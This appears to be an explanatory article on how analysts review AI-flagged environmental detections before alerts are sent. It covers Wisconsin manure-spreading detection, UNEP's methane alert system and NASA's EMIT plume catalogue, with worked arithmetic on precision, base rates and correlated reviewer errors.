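# Analyst review of AI-generated environmental alerts before they are sent

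## What analyst review is and why automated detections need it

In analyst review, a trained person checks an environmental alert and decides whether to send it. Governments, space agencies and conservation groups run software over satellite images, camera feeds and underwater sound to look for methane leaks, forest clearing, oil slicks, wildfires and whales. Anything the software flags is called a detection, and no one has looked at it yet. If one or more analysts accept it as real, it becomes a confirmed detection. The message then sent to a government, a company or a ship is called a notification, or alert.

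The United Nations uses AI to look for methane emissions because there is so much satellite data to search. Its analysts get through 12 to 15 times more data with AI than without it, according to *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a release from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). Analysts review the detections because the events are rare, and even good software raises many false alarms when it searches a great many images for rare events.

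### One detection, from satellite to field

In February and March 2023, Stanford University researchers worked with the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources, the state's environmental regulator, to test a system for detecting manure spread on winter fields (Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, 2025). Manure washes off frozen ground into streams and lakes. In those two months, Wisconsin generally bars its largest livestock farms from spreading liquid manure anywhere and from spreading solid manure on frozen or snow-covered fields.

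One of the detections dates from 2 February. The company Planet's satellites photograph the state almost daily, at three metres per pixel. The researchers' model searched the images around the large farms, drew a box around anything that looked like spread manure and gave each box a score between 0 and 1. Staff at the department's central office then reviewed the detection on screen. Summer images of the same field helped them most, since a dark shape that is also there in summer is probably a shrub, a building or a road. They judged this detection more likely than not to be manure and passed it to a regional specialist, which served as the notification. The specialists then verified detections by visiting fields and talking to farmers, a step called the field check. The department confirmed that this detection was manure and classed it as legal because someone had spread it in late January,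 before the ban began. Older satellite images supported this.

The software and the office were both right, and there was nothing to enforce. People had to determine whether the event was real, where it was, and who was responsible. The image coordinates gave the location, but identifying who was responsible took local knowledge. For example, one specialist ruled out a large farm because the manure on the field was solid and that farm produced only liquid manure.

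The researchers still had to decide which detections were worth sending. They forwarded to the department only those that scored above 0.5 and were on fields where a large farm could spread at other times of year. Even so, the department confirmed 64 cases of spreading but found only 11 to be clear violations. The others came from smaller farms outside the ban or from before 1 February. Given these results, department staff doubted that the tool was worth adopting. The Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group that ran a parallel trial, liked the tool better because the group also wanted to document legal spreading.

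Methane leaks raise the same questions, and it is easier to be wrong about who is responsible. In *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) tells governments that a UN notification may name the wrong operator, and that officials should confirm the name before passing the notification on. It adds that a notification may be correct even if the operator finds no leak, because the leak may have been brief. Field checks in Wisconsin had a similar weakness. The department and the advocacy group both followed up on five of the same detections and disagreed about one. The department confirmed manure where the group's volunteer saw only snow, perhaps because more snow had fallen between the two visits.

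### The arithmetic of rare events

A false alarm is a detection or notification of an event that did not happen. A missed event is a real event that led to no notification because the software or the analyst passed it over. Precision is the share of detections or notifications that are real events, and recall is the share of real events that the system finds. The base rate is how common real events are among everything examined. The threshold is the score above which the software flags something. Lowering it finds more real events but also produces more false alarms.

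In an invented example, 500 of 100,000 satellite scenes contain an event, a base rate of 0.5%. The software finds 80% of the events, which is 400, and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,500 empty scenes, which is 995. Only 400 of the 1,395 detections are real, despite the 1% error rate on empty scenes. An analyst then reviews the detections, wrongly rejecting 5% of the true ones and wrongly accepting 5% of the false ones. After that, the system also requires agreement from a second analyst, who works independently and has the same error rates.

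| Stage | Real events kept | False detections kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 400 | 995 | 29% | 80% |
| One analyst | 380 | about 50 | 88% | 76% |
| Two independent analysts, both must accept | 361 | 2 or 3 | over 99% | 72% |

Before the software runs, the odds that a scene contains an event are 1 to 199. The software is 80 times as likely to flag an event as an empty scene (80% against 1%), so the odds that a detection is real are 80 to 199, or about 0.4 to 1. The analyst is 19 times as likely to accept a real detection as a false one (95% against 5%), which raises the odds to about 7.6 to 1. A second independent analyst multiplies them by 19 again, to about 145 to 1. Each analyst also rejects 5% of the real detections they review, which multiplies recall by 0.95.

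Precision here depends heavily on the base rate. If ten times as many scenes held an event, the same software would reach a precision of 81% without an analyst. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) notes that for methane, with hundreds of thousands of scenes and few real leaks, a 1% false-positive rate could still yield more false plumes than true ones. Real software can have a higher rate than that. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Allen, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the UN's models found 78% of plumes with an 8% false-positive rate at sites new to it. With those rates, precision in the invented example would drop below 5%. The UN's own precision should be much higher, since leaks are presumably far more common at monitored sites than in scenes picked at random.

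In the Wisconsin trial, the model scanned 40,995 images and the department received 533 detections. Its office staff passed on 123 for follow-up, and specialists confirmed manure at 64. Desk review therefore raised precision from 12% to 52%. The odds that a detection was correct rose by a factor of about eight, which is less than the factor of 19 for the invented analyst but still a large gain from looking at images in an office.

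It is much less clear how many real events the desk review missed, because Rothbacher and colleagues treated every screened-out detection as false. There is one hint that some were real. The department and the advocacy group both received 57 of the same detections. For 24 of these, only the group's volunteers followed up, and they found manure at eight. The sample is tiny, and the department may have had other reasons for leaving those sites alone, but it looks as though the office screened out some real spreading.

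A desk review of this kind also could not have found the spreading that the model never flagged. In the invented example, the software missed 100 events, and an analyst who sees only detections can lower recall from 80% but cannot raise it. Finding the missed events requires either searching scenes that the software left unflagged or lowering the threshold, which gives the analyst more work. Suppose a lower threshold lets the software find 90% of events while it flags 5% of empty scenes. The analyst must then review 5,425 detections, nearly four times as many as before. After review, recall is 85.5%, which is higher than before, but precision is much lower, at 63%.

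Wisconsin also had to choose a cut-off score. In both trials, field checks confirmed about 35% of the detections that scored above 0.8 and fewer than 10% of those between 0.5 and 0.6. Those figures make a cut-off at 0.5 easy to defend, but it meant that the department never looked at lower-scoring detections, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed a significant amount of spreading.

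### Why two analysts are not independent

The 99% in the table depends on the two analysts making unrelated mistakes. The theory behind multiple reviewers has the same condition. As *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) sets out, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, provided that each is right more often than not and that they decide independently. When their errors go together, high agreement could mean that everyone is right or that everyone has made the same mistake. (The paper is about language models that screen research articles, but the logic carries over.)

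Analysts share mistakes because they look at the same image. Some minerals produce a signal that resembles methane, and if one analyst mistakes a rock for methane, a colleague with the same training will quite likely do the same. Suppose that the second analyst in the example accepts half of the 50 false detections that the first accepted, whereas an analyst whose mistakes were independent of the first's would have accepted 5%. About 25 false detections remain, and precision is 94%. If the second analyst accepts all 50, the extra review removes no false alarms.

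Analysts also see each other's work, which can influence their decisions. At NASA, later reviewers of methane plumes judge candidates that an earlier reviewer has already outlined. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a paper from another field, describes a dataset review in which second reviewers could read the entire first review before deciding. They accepted 673 of 800 unchanged, and in three batches of more than 110 records each, they accepted every one. The first reviews may simply have been good, but the paper treats the agreement as a measure of consistency, and it should not be read as 800 independent confirmations.

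Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests or to overlook what it did not flag. It pushes analysts in the same direction even when they work separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both tendencies from aviation and task monitoring. It also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took more effort.

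Confirmation bias is the tendency to find events where one expects them and to doubt them elsewhere. Růžička and colleagues suspect it among methane analysts, who may be readier to confirm a faint plume when it lies beside something that looks like a gas plant. This bias is hard to correct for because leaks are in fact more common at gas plants, and an analyst who ignored that would discard information about the base rate. It becomes a problem when analysts also look harder at places where they have found leaks before. The catalogue of past finds then reflects where people looked as well as where gas escaped, and it shapes what the next analyst expects.

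### Where the analyst sits

Monitoring systems place the analyst in one of three positions. The most cautious is to have an analyst review every detection before an alert is sent, as the UN does with methane. Recipients then get only the false alarms that an analyst has accepted. But the workload grows with the number of detections, and each alert has to wait for review. Růžička and colleagues say manual review of methane imagery can run weeks or months behind the satellite.

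Sending people only the uncertain cases reduces the number of reviews. Muric and Minton (2026) analyse this arrangement in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, using two thresholds. The system accepts everything above the upper threshold, rejects everything below the lower one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. If the score *p* is the true probability that an event is real, a system that picks the likelier answer is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. The value of reviewing a case equals this error probability, so it peaks at a score of 0.5, where review prevents an error half the time, and falls to one in twenty at 0.95. A fixed number of reviews should therefore go to the scores nearest 0.5, at least when a missed event and a false alarm are equally bad. If missed events are worse, the range of scores sent for review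 should be lower.

In this model, all the false alarms come from automatic acceptances and all the missed events from automatic rejections, because Muric and Minton assume that reviewers never err. They also assume that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that 95% of cases scored 0.95 are real. That second assumption did not hold in Wisconsin, where about 35% of detections scored above 0.8 were confirmed. A rule that accepted those detections automatically would have sent nearly two false alarms for every real event. An agency would need to check its scores against field results before letting any detection skip review.

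The fastest arrangement is to send alerts automatically and correct them later. With the software in the invented example, seven messages in ten would be wrong, so this only makes sense with a much higher threshold or a higher base rate. Růžička and colleagues argue that it is already feasible for large methane plumes, and they accept that smaller ones will be missed as a result. They also expect confident but wrong alerts to quickly damage such a system's credibility. Later correction also requires somebody to report the mistake. By the IEA's count, only about 12% of the UN's methane notifications drew any response in 2025, so if a system relied on recipients to point out false alarms, very few would be reported.

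## How UN analysts check methane plumes before notifying governments and operators

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) to tell governments and companies about methane leaks that satellites detect. It piloted the system during 2023 and began full operation that December. By June 2026, it had issued more than 5,000 notifications across 33 countries (UNEP, 2026). Stopping a large leak slows warming soon afterwards because methane is about 80 times as powerful a greenhouse gas as carbon dioxide over 20 years but lasts only about a decade in the air.

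UNEP first searches with instruments such as TROPOMI, which covers much of the globe daily at low resolution and shows regions where methane is unusually high. Analysts then look through sharper images of those regions or aim a high-resolution satellite at them. They don't notify anyone until they can trace the methane to a particular facility in a sharper image.

### Turning sunlight into a methane map

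The sharper images come from imaging spectrometers and multispectral instruments. Imaging spectrometers split the light from each pixel into hundreds of narrow bands. NASA's EMIT, on the International Space Station, records the land it passes over in scenes about 75 kilometres across, with 60-metre pixels. The Italian satellite PRISMA and the German satellite EnMAP have 30-metre pixels but record only the areas their operators schedule. Europe's Sentinel-2 and the American Landsat satellites carry multispectral instruments, which record a handful of broad bands. Methane is much harder to pick out in their images, but together they cover the globe about every two days. Allen and colleagues estimate that analysts have a 90% chance of seeing a leak in these images only if it releases more than two tonnes an hour.

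Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths. For the spectrometers, software measures how strongly each pixel shows that pattern with a calculation called a matched filter:

*α* = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ *t* / (*t*ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ *t*)

Here *x* is the pixel's spectrum, *μ* is the average spectrum of the background, and *t* is the change that one unit of extra methane would make to that average. *Σ* is a matrix of how the wavelengths vary together across the background. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to wavelengths that vary a lot anyway. The result, *α*, estimates the extra methane along the light's path, in parts per million times metres. Repeating this for every pixel turns hundreds of bands into a single map.

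The filter can mistake other things for methane because they also shift a spectrum in the direction *t*. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) lists roads, solar panels, mountain ranges and desert dunes among the usual look-alikes. Using a wider range of wavelengths helps because it describes the background better. A model trained on the wide version of the filter scored 63 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while the same kind of model trained on the standard version scored 54.

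Sentinel-2 and Landsat have few spectral bands, so analysts compare two infrared bands in which methane absorbs different amounts of light. They then compare the result with a clear image of the same place from the previous few months. Changes on the ground between the two images can look like methane, as can smoke, thin cloud and cloud shadow.

### What the analyst does

Each morning at 06:30 GMT, software downloads new Sentinel-2 and Landsat images of more than 3,800 monitored sites and runs the MARS-S2L model on them. A separate model searches whole scenes from the spectrometers, including places that nobody has monitored. Both models are neural networks that estimate the probability that each pixel lies inside a plume. Groups of high-probability pixels appear as outlines on the analyst's screen.

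UNEP runs five copies of the network on the spectrometer data and averages their outputs. The copies have the same design and training data, but their training started from different random settings. Their outputs tend to be similar for real plumes and to differ for terrain that was rare in training, so averaging removes many false alarms.

An analyst opens the scene in a program called PlumeViewer and checks each outline against several kinds of evidence. For many plumes, the analyst first checks wind speed and direction, because gas should stretch downwind from its source. Map layers of known wells, pipelines and other infrastructure show whether anything at the upwind end could leak. The satellite's colour picture helps when the base map is out of date. For faint plumes, earlier and later images of the same spot are often the most useful evidence, because a dune or patch of unusual rock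 mistaken for methane keeps its shape when the wind turns.

The analyst then accepts the model's outline or draws a better one, and deletes everything else in the scene with one click. Redrawing matters because the estimate of how much gas is escaping depends on which pixels the outline includes. Labelling a Sentinel-2 or Landsat image by hand could take Allen's team up to five minutes.

Analysts know where a possible plume is and what has leaked there before, but the spectrometer model doesn't receive this information. Růžička and colleagues tested a version that also received the location. It raised about 2,400 false alarms in a test where a comparable model with wind data but no location raised about 5,600. They still left location out of the working system, because a model could memorise the sites of past leaks and then do badly in new areas. It is sensible to have the software assess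 a faint streak without its location and a person apply knowledge of the site afterwards. This does not fully remove the confirmation bias described earlier, because the model was trained on plumes that analysts had found, mostly around places where they expected leaks.

At least two analysts verify each plume, and a third must confirm it before UNEP notifies governments or operators. Růžička and colleagues describe the first two as independent, and Allen and colleagues specify that the third is a different person. The protection this gives depends on how often later analysts overrule earlier ones, but neither paper reports that rate. Růžička and colleagues suggest comparing UNEP's labels with NASA's to study agreement between experts, which would be a good start. Allen and colleagues describe only five analysts handling the daily images, so the same few people presumably check each other's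 work month after month and come to share habits.

Even when three checks work as intended, they reject some real plumes. With the 5% error rate of the hypothetical analysts in the first section, three independent reviewers would let through almost no false plumes, but they would also reject 14% of real ones.

### How much work the models save

Růžička and colleagues tested their models on 200 full EMIT scenes, 105 of which contained plumes. Analysts had marked 311 plumes in total. The simplest method they compared against was the wide matched filter alone, with outlines drawn around any area above a fixed methane level.

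| Method | Plumes found | Plumes missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched filter with a fixed threshold | 225 | 86 | 79,273 | 0.3% | 72% |
| One model (average of five) | 213 | 98 | 3,565 | 6% | 68% |
| Ensemble of five models | 207 | 104 | 1,501 | 12% | 67% |

The filter alone produced almost 400 false alarms per scene, too many for anyone to review, while the ensemble produced seven or eight. The ensemble missed 18 more plumes than the filter did, but this looks like a good tradeoff because no analyst would have found those 18 among 79,000 false outlines. Still, seven of every eight outlines from the best system were wrong, which is about the precision of the Wisconsin manure model before office staff reviewed its detections.

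MARS-S2L also has low precision at new sites, which its headline figures of 78% recall and an 8% false-positive rate don't show. Those figures come from 697 new sites, which supplied 15,655 images but only 227 plumes. The model found about 176 of the plumes and raised nearly 1,200 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its alerts that were real plumes, was 13%. At sites it had seen in training, its error rates were almost the same, but its precision was 41% because plumes were about four times as common. Both precision figures are better than the 5% or less in the invented example.

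A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more plumes. When Allen and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.98, precision across the whole test set rose from 31% to 69%, and recall fell from 79% to 58%. An automatic system using the higher threshold would miss about two plumes in five, and about three in every ten messages it sent would be false alarms. Allen and colleagues chose the lower threshold because analysts would be checking the results anyway.

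The stated reason for reviewing every prediction before notification is that a person has to work out whom to contact, which would be necessary even if the detector were perfect. No complete and current database of oil and gas facility owners exists, and ownership changes often.

### Eleven months of use

UNEP began using the spectrometer models in 2025. Over eleven months, the models processed 25,024 scenes, and analysts verified 2,851 of the plumes the models outlined. They deleted another 28,738 outlines as false alarms, about ten for every plume they kept. Precision was about 14% for EMIT, close to the test result, and under 5% for EnMAP, whose images were not in the training data.

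Those figures cover only the outlines that analysts checked. Another 112,778 were still waiting for review, more than three times as many as analysts had dealt with. In the release from UNRIC, UNEP says that analysts review every AI-flagged detection before a notification goes out. No notification is sent without review, but the statement is misleading about detections because most of them had not been reviewed.

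The backlog may be less alarming than its size suggests. An analyst can accept one plume in a scene without clearing the other outlines, so analysts have probably already glanced at some of the waiting outlines and ignored them. Still, if only one in a hundred is real, the backlog holds about 1,100 plumes. Clearing it at one minute per outline would take around 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of one analyst's time, not counting any second opinion. The software adds little delay, as a single model takes less than two seconds per scene on a laptop. Růžička and colleagues want a better way to rank the outlines and to reject some of them automatically. Ranking seems safer, because analysts can still check the low-ranked outlines if they have time.

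### Why most verified plumes led to no notification

Of the 2,851 verified plumes, 834 led to notifications. Most of the rest came from sectors that MARS notifications did not yet cover, and were not rejected by the third analyst. According to The Chemical Engineer's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (2026), notifications had covered only oil and gas facilities until UNEP announced an expansion to coal and waste in 2026. Of the verified plumes, 1,252 came from oil and gas, 1,005 from coal, 577 from waste and 17 from other sources. The number from coal was high partly because UNEP was surveying coal mines during those months for a separate programme on steel.

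Policy therefore explains about 1,600 of the 2,017 plumes that led to no notification. If all 834 notifications concerned oil and gas, UNEP notified two-thirds of eligible plumes, leaving about 420 unexplained. According to Allen and colleagues, UNEP notifies when a detection is recent and analysts can attribute it to a facility. Many of the 420 were probably too old, since UNEP loaded large batches of scenes into the system in the spring and autumn of 2025 and also found plumes in satellite archives. Others may have been hard to attribute because several facilities stood close together. The third analyst will have stopped some too, though there is no count of these.

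The expansion could more than double the number of plumes that qualify. Each plume will need a third analyst and an identified operator. The models are also weaker on coal than on oil and gas.

### The plumes that people found

In the UNRIC release, UNEP reports that AI flagged 80–85% of confirmed detections before expert review, so people must have found the other 15–20%. Růžička and colleagues report that, during the eleven months, analysts found 1,076 plumes that the spectrometer models had missed, or 27% of all verified plumes. The share was 21% for oil and gas, 19% for waste and 37% for coal. UNEP's 15–20% is close to the oil and gas share, as expected, since its release is about that sector.

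Analysts search the methane map themselves to find plumes that MARS-S2L missed. When they open a scene to check an outline, they also see the faint streaks around it. PlumeViewer draws a square around each place where analysts have verified a plume before, which directs their attention to known sources. The missed plumes tended to be smaller. At Meseta Espinosa in Argentina, for example, MARS-S2L failed to flag a weak plume on 21 March 2025, four days before it flagged a stronger one from the same site.

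This is an advantage over a review in which people see only what the software has picked out, as in Wisconsin. However, 80–85% is not the system's recall, because neither total includes plumes that both the model and the analysts missed, including those in scenes that no analyst opened. Counting those plumes takes a separate audit, such as the one NASA made of its own methane catalogue.

### What happens when plumes become training data

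UNEP adds verified plumes to the training data for the next version of each model. Allen and colleagues plan to retrain MARS-S2L every three or four months. Retraining should correct many errors. Coal mines often lie in mountains, where plumes take different shapes from those over flat oil fields, and the original training data included few coal plumes. The 589 coal plumes that analysts found by hand are especially valuable for retraining because the model cannot yet find plumes like them.

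Analysts' mistakes also enter the training data. If they accept a patch of rock as methane, the next model learns to flag similar rock, and if they mark an image with a faint plume as empty, it learns to ignore similar plumes. One false plume could end up in many of MARS-S2L's training images, because its developers copy the methane from verified plumes into images without any. About half the plumes in its training data are simulated this way. A version trained without simulated plumes found only 47% of plumes at new sites, compared with 78% for the version trained with them.

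Testing may not reveal mistakes that the model and the analysts share, because analysts also label the test images, so a shared mistake counts as a success. Allen and colleagues avoided this in one check by using images of experiments in which Stanford researchers released methane at known rates. MARS-S2L detected every release above three tonnes an hour but only five of the thirteen between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour. It raised no false alarms, but only six of the images had no release.

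The growing backlog makes this worse. Analysts who are short of time will be tempted to check the outlines and skip the rest of the map. They would then supply few examples of plumes that the current model had missed, so each new version would be trained mainly on plumes the previous one could already detect.

### Who receives a notification

Once a third analyst has confirmed a plume, UNEP prepares a report with a picture of it, the facility's name and location, the likely owner and operator, the estimated emission rate and the number of earlier detections there. UNEP sends the report to an official nominated by the government, known as a focal point, or to the country's permanent representative to UNEP if there is no focal point. It notifies companies directly only if they belong to the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0, a UNEP programme in which members report their emissions. One notification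 may cover several facilities.

Recipients decide what to do. After a few days, a UNEP case manager asks whether anyone has acted and requests a feedback form. According to UNEP's *How MARS works*, the data become public 30 days after detection, so recipients cannot keep a leak secret for long by not responding.

In their guidance for governments, the IEA and UNEP set out five steps and suggest deadlines for each. The urgency depends on how much gas is escaping and whether the same source has leaked before.

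| Step | Urgent | Fast | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government assigns an official, who classifies the notification | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| Official notifies the likely operator and other authorities | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| Operator finds the source, repairs it or plans a repair, and files a form | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Official verifies the response | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
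| Government records the event and reports back to UNEP | 8 days | 16 days | 24 days |
| Total | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |

None of this is binding, and the IEA calls the timelines ambitious. The second step is the most vulnerable to an error by UNEP's analysts, since an official has a day or two to pass on an alert that may blame the wrong company.

Few recipients respond. The Standard's *Data-driven action key in reducing methane emissions* reported a response rate of 1% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, and UNEP put it at 13% in June 2026. UNEP counts a response when somebody investigates and sends information back, so a reply that no leak was found would count. UNEP's target is 80% by 2030, a rate ten countries have already reached.

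A few countries can largely determine the worldwide response rate. Between January 2024 and February 2026, MARS-S2L detections led to 2,776 notified plumes, 1,374 of them in Turkmenistan. A government that receives hundreds of notifications and answers few will greatly lower the average, however often others respond.

### From notification to repair

The Libyan case, at Zaggut Station in the Waha oil field, is a simple example of the process. Oil fields often burn off unwanted gas in a flare, but wind had blown this one out, so unburned methane was escaping. The newly installed spectrometer model outlined the plume in an EMIT image, analysts confirmed it, and UNEP sent a notification. The operator made the easy repair of relighting the flare on 6 June 2025. Růžička and colleagues count this as the first repair that their models made possible.

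Other cases took much longer. Růžička and colleagues describe the one in Oman, and Allen and colleagues describe the rest.

| Place | What had failed | First reported detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest Oman and Jahlah North, Oman | A valve and a flowline | February 2025 | Repaired within 48 hours of notification |
| Meseta Espinosa, Argentina | A separator | March 2025 | Repaired on 9 June 2025, two days after the last detection |
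| Northern Balguyy, Turkmenistan | Worn pipelines | July 2024 | Repaired after a third round of notifications in June 2025 |
| Middle Caspian Basin, Kazakhstan | A valve | June 2023 | Valve replaced on 7 April 2025 |
| Kamil Field, Yemen | A well casing, deep underground | August 2022 | Well shut permanently on 13 April 2025 |

Fixing a faulty valve in Oman took two days, while a repair in Kazakhstan was completed more than seven months after the last of the nine detections that led to the notifications. The difficulty of the repairs explains only part of this difference.

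In Yemen, most of the delay came before the notification. EMIT detected the leak in August 2022, and analysts later found 130 plumes from the site in Sentinel-2 and Landsat images, the oldest from January of that year. Yemen had no focal point until December 2024. UNEP then sent a notification summarising the case, and the operator traced the gas to the broken casing. It paused production and tried to repair the well, but satellites kept detecting new plumes, and the operator eventually closed the well. The site had released about 19,000 tonnes of methane in the preceding year.

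Continued monitoring was useful here because it revealed failed repairs. It is weaker evidence that a repair has succeeded, because a leak that shrinks from five tonnes an hour to one may no longer be visible in Sentinel-2 images. UNEP therefore also asks operators what they did.

By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed that 46 major sources in 13 countries had been dealt with, five of them since June, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). That is under 1% of the more than 5,000 notifications, but this figure understates the share of sources fixed because many notifications concern the same leak. The 2,776 plumes found with MARS-S2L came from 458 sources, about six each. If UNEP's notifications covered only those sources, about one in ten would now be fixed. The true share is lower because other satellites have led to notifications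 about further sites.

### Why most recipients stay silent

Recipients who do not reply to notifications give no reasons, so the evidence about why they don't is indirect. Distrust is a plausible reason, since notifications can name the wrong operator or arrive after a brief leak has ended. UNEP has not published the share of its notifications that turned out to be false, which could help persuade sceptical oil companies. It would struggle to calculate that share because it receives replies to only 13% of its notifications.

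But distrust does not explain the pattern of responses very well. The ten countries that answer at least 80% of their notifications receive them from the same analysts as everyone else. UNEP already required a third analyst's confirmation when the response rate was 1%, so a stricter check cannot explain the rise to 12%. A government that thought an alert was wrong could investigate and say so, and that would count as a response.

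A lack of authority and staff is a better explanation. Yemen's case progressed once there was an official to receive it. In Algeria, a gas disposal facility at Hassi Messaoud had been leaking since at least 1999, and researchers had identified the emissions in satellite images from 2021. UNEP began sending notifications based on MARS-S2L in June 2024, Algeria designated focal points, and UNEP presented the case again at a training it held in the country. The leak, of about 27,500 tonnes a year, stopped that October. People had known about it for years, but now particular officials had the job of dealing with it. The IEA's advice fits this explanation, as it urges governments to give focal points enough resources and clear legal power to make operators respond.

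UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, puts more weight on the will to act. With leaks now visible from space, she said in June 2026, "inaction is not an oversight — it is a choice." Her point has some merit, since UNEP says that many large leaks need only simple repairs at little or no cost. But an operator may still gain too little from the saved gas to bother, and MARS cannot penalise anyone. The US super-emitter program and the EU's methane law try to add pressure through legal duties.

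Incentives and authority are hard to separate in practice, because an official without legal power cannot give a reluctant company a reason to act. Membership of the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership helps a little, since it lets UNEP contact the company directly. In Nigeria, the Italian oil company Eni acknowledged a notification within 12 days, and UNEP later confirmed that the leak had been dealt with. Within weeks of that confirmation, a company outside the partnership took over the gas plant, and UNEP could no longer notify the operator directly.

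## What reviewers miss: NASA's audit of its methane catalogue and blind release tests

NASA has come closer than UNEP to measuring how many plumes its analysts miss. NASA researchers ran new software over two years of images from the EMIT spectrometer and compared the results with the plumes analysts had already outlined for the agency's methane catalogue.

### Three reviewers

Analysts at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California compile the catalogue in three rounds. Reviewer 1 searches the methane maps of each day's scenes and outlines anything that looks like a plume. Reviewer 2 confirms or rejects each outline using images from other dates and background statistics. Reviewer 3 makes a final analysis before publication. NASA says it uses manual review to reduce the risk of false positives. *EMIT Greenhouse Gas Algorithms* (Brodrick, Thorpe and colleagues, 2023) describes a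 process that keeps only the plumes reviewers are most confident about.

Only Reviewer 1 searches for plumes. The other two can remove an outline but don't look for plumes that Reviewer 1 missed, so the catalogue's recall depends heavily on one person's search. Outsiders also had trouble spotting omissions, because NASA released methane maps only for scenes in which its analysts had identified a plume. Anyone who wanted to check another scene had to compute a map from the raw measurements.

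### Reviewer 0

On 1 January 2026, JPL added an automated search that runs daily before the three human reviews. Růžička and colleagues, who built it, call it Reviewer 0. It uses the same ensemble of five neural networks as UNEP to outline anything plume-shaped on the methane map, then checks whether the light from each outlined area has the spectrum methane would produce.

The second step is useful because a matched filter reduces each pixel to a single number. A patch of rock can get a high number even if its full spectrum is a poor match for methane. Reviewer 0 therefore goes back to the full spectrum. It picks 40 points inside the outline and pairs each with a point outside that looks similar at wavelengths where methane absorbs little or no light. It then divides the brightness inside by the brightness outside, wavelength by wavelength. If methane is the only difference between the two,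 the ratio should be nearly flat apart from dips where methane absorbs. The software fits this curve to the ratio:

*r*(*λ*) ≈ *p*(*λ*) · exp(−*α* *k*(*λ*))

Here *r* is the measured ratio at wavelength *λ*, and *k* is how strongly methane absorbs light at that wavelength, known from laboratory work. The exponential is the Beer–Lambert law, under which each extra layer of gas absorbs the same fraction of the light that reaches it. The amount of extra methane, *α*, is the value that gives the best fit. The polynomial *p* is a smooth curve that accounts for any remaining difference in the ground. The score, *D*, is the average absolute gap between the measured ratio and the fitted curve, judged mostly between 2,100 and 2,440 nanometres. A real plume should have a low *D* and a large *α*.

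To pass review, a false candidate must now look like a plume on the map and also have methane's spectrum, and few do both. The spectral check is closer to the independent second opinion in the first section's invented example than a second analyst looking at the same map would be, because the two checks use different information and tend to fail on different candidates.

Růžička and colleagues tested the method on 3,175 scenes from 21 days with very large known leaks and 22 days with no known leaks. Every candidate with a *D* below 0.3 overlapped a known plume, but only some of those between 0.3 and 0.5 did. This result makes the 0.3 cut-off look somewhat better than it is, because they chose it after seeing these scores. They also left out candidates of 25 pixels or fewer, and they acknowledge that the strict cut-off misses smaller leaks.

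Analysts with more time can check more candidates. In a simulation by Růžička and colleagues, an analyst who inspected the top 1,000 candidates found 71% more plumes when the list was ranked by spectral fit than when it was ranked by the neural networks' confidence.

A looser cut-off usually makes sense when people will check the results. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) recommends this approach for a model built for another satellite. The model's sensitive setting kept 21 of 22 reference plumes with eight false positives, few enough for a person to review. The paper recommends the strict setting for regulatory reporting and for automatically tracing plumes to their sources, where every detection must be defensible. JPL chose a strict setting even though analysts check the alerts. Růžička and colleagues justify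 this choice on the grounds that false alarms are annoying, which seems reasonable as long as Reviewer 1 keeps searching for the plumes the alerts miss.

### The first three months

Between January and March 2026, Reviewer 0 processed 7,976 scenes and raised 46 alerts, about one every two days. JPL's analysts judged 43 correct and one incorrect. The other two were unclear, and one of them may have been the tail of a plume drifting from a source elsewhere.

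That is a precision of 93% if the unclear alerts count as errors and 98% if they are excluded. No other methane detector covered so far comes close, but 46 alerts are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. One mistake in 44 decided cases is compatible with a long-run error rate as high as 12%. "Correct" here means that an analyst accepted the plume into the review process, and Reviewers 2 and 3 could still reject it.

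Reviewer 0 sent these alerts to analysts, not to operators or governments, so the three months are evidence about automatic searching and only indirectly about automatic notification. An operator would also need to know which facility the gas came from, and the spectral fit does not help identify it. Růžička and colleagues describe full automation as feasible and say they needed analysts only to measure how well the system worked. That is a fair reading of the results for detecting large plumes.

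The gain in speed is clearer. Some scenes had previously waited more than a month before an analyst saw them. EMIT recorded one very large leak on 21 February, and Reviewer 0 flagged it on 24 February. The same day, JPL told UNEP and Carbon Mapper, which monitors emissions by satellite. Carbon Mapper scheduled the Tanager-1 satellite to image the site on 27 February, and the image showed no plume. Růžička and colleagues conclude that the leak had stopped. It probably had, but a single image cannot show whether the leak was repaired or is intermittent.

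### What a review costs in time

JPL's analysts estimated that they need about 26 minutes to verify and outline a plume when the background is complex. They need about 10 minutes to reject a false alarm, since they may have to study the infrastructure in sharper images and look for the same pattern on earlier dates. Both estimates cover only Reviewer 0's high-confidence alerts, and many weaker candidates would take much less time to dismiss.

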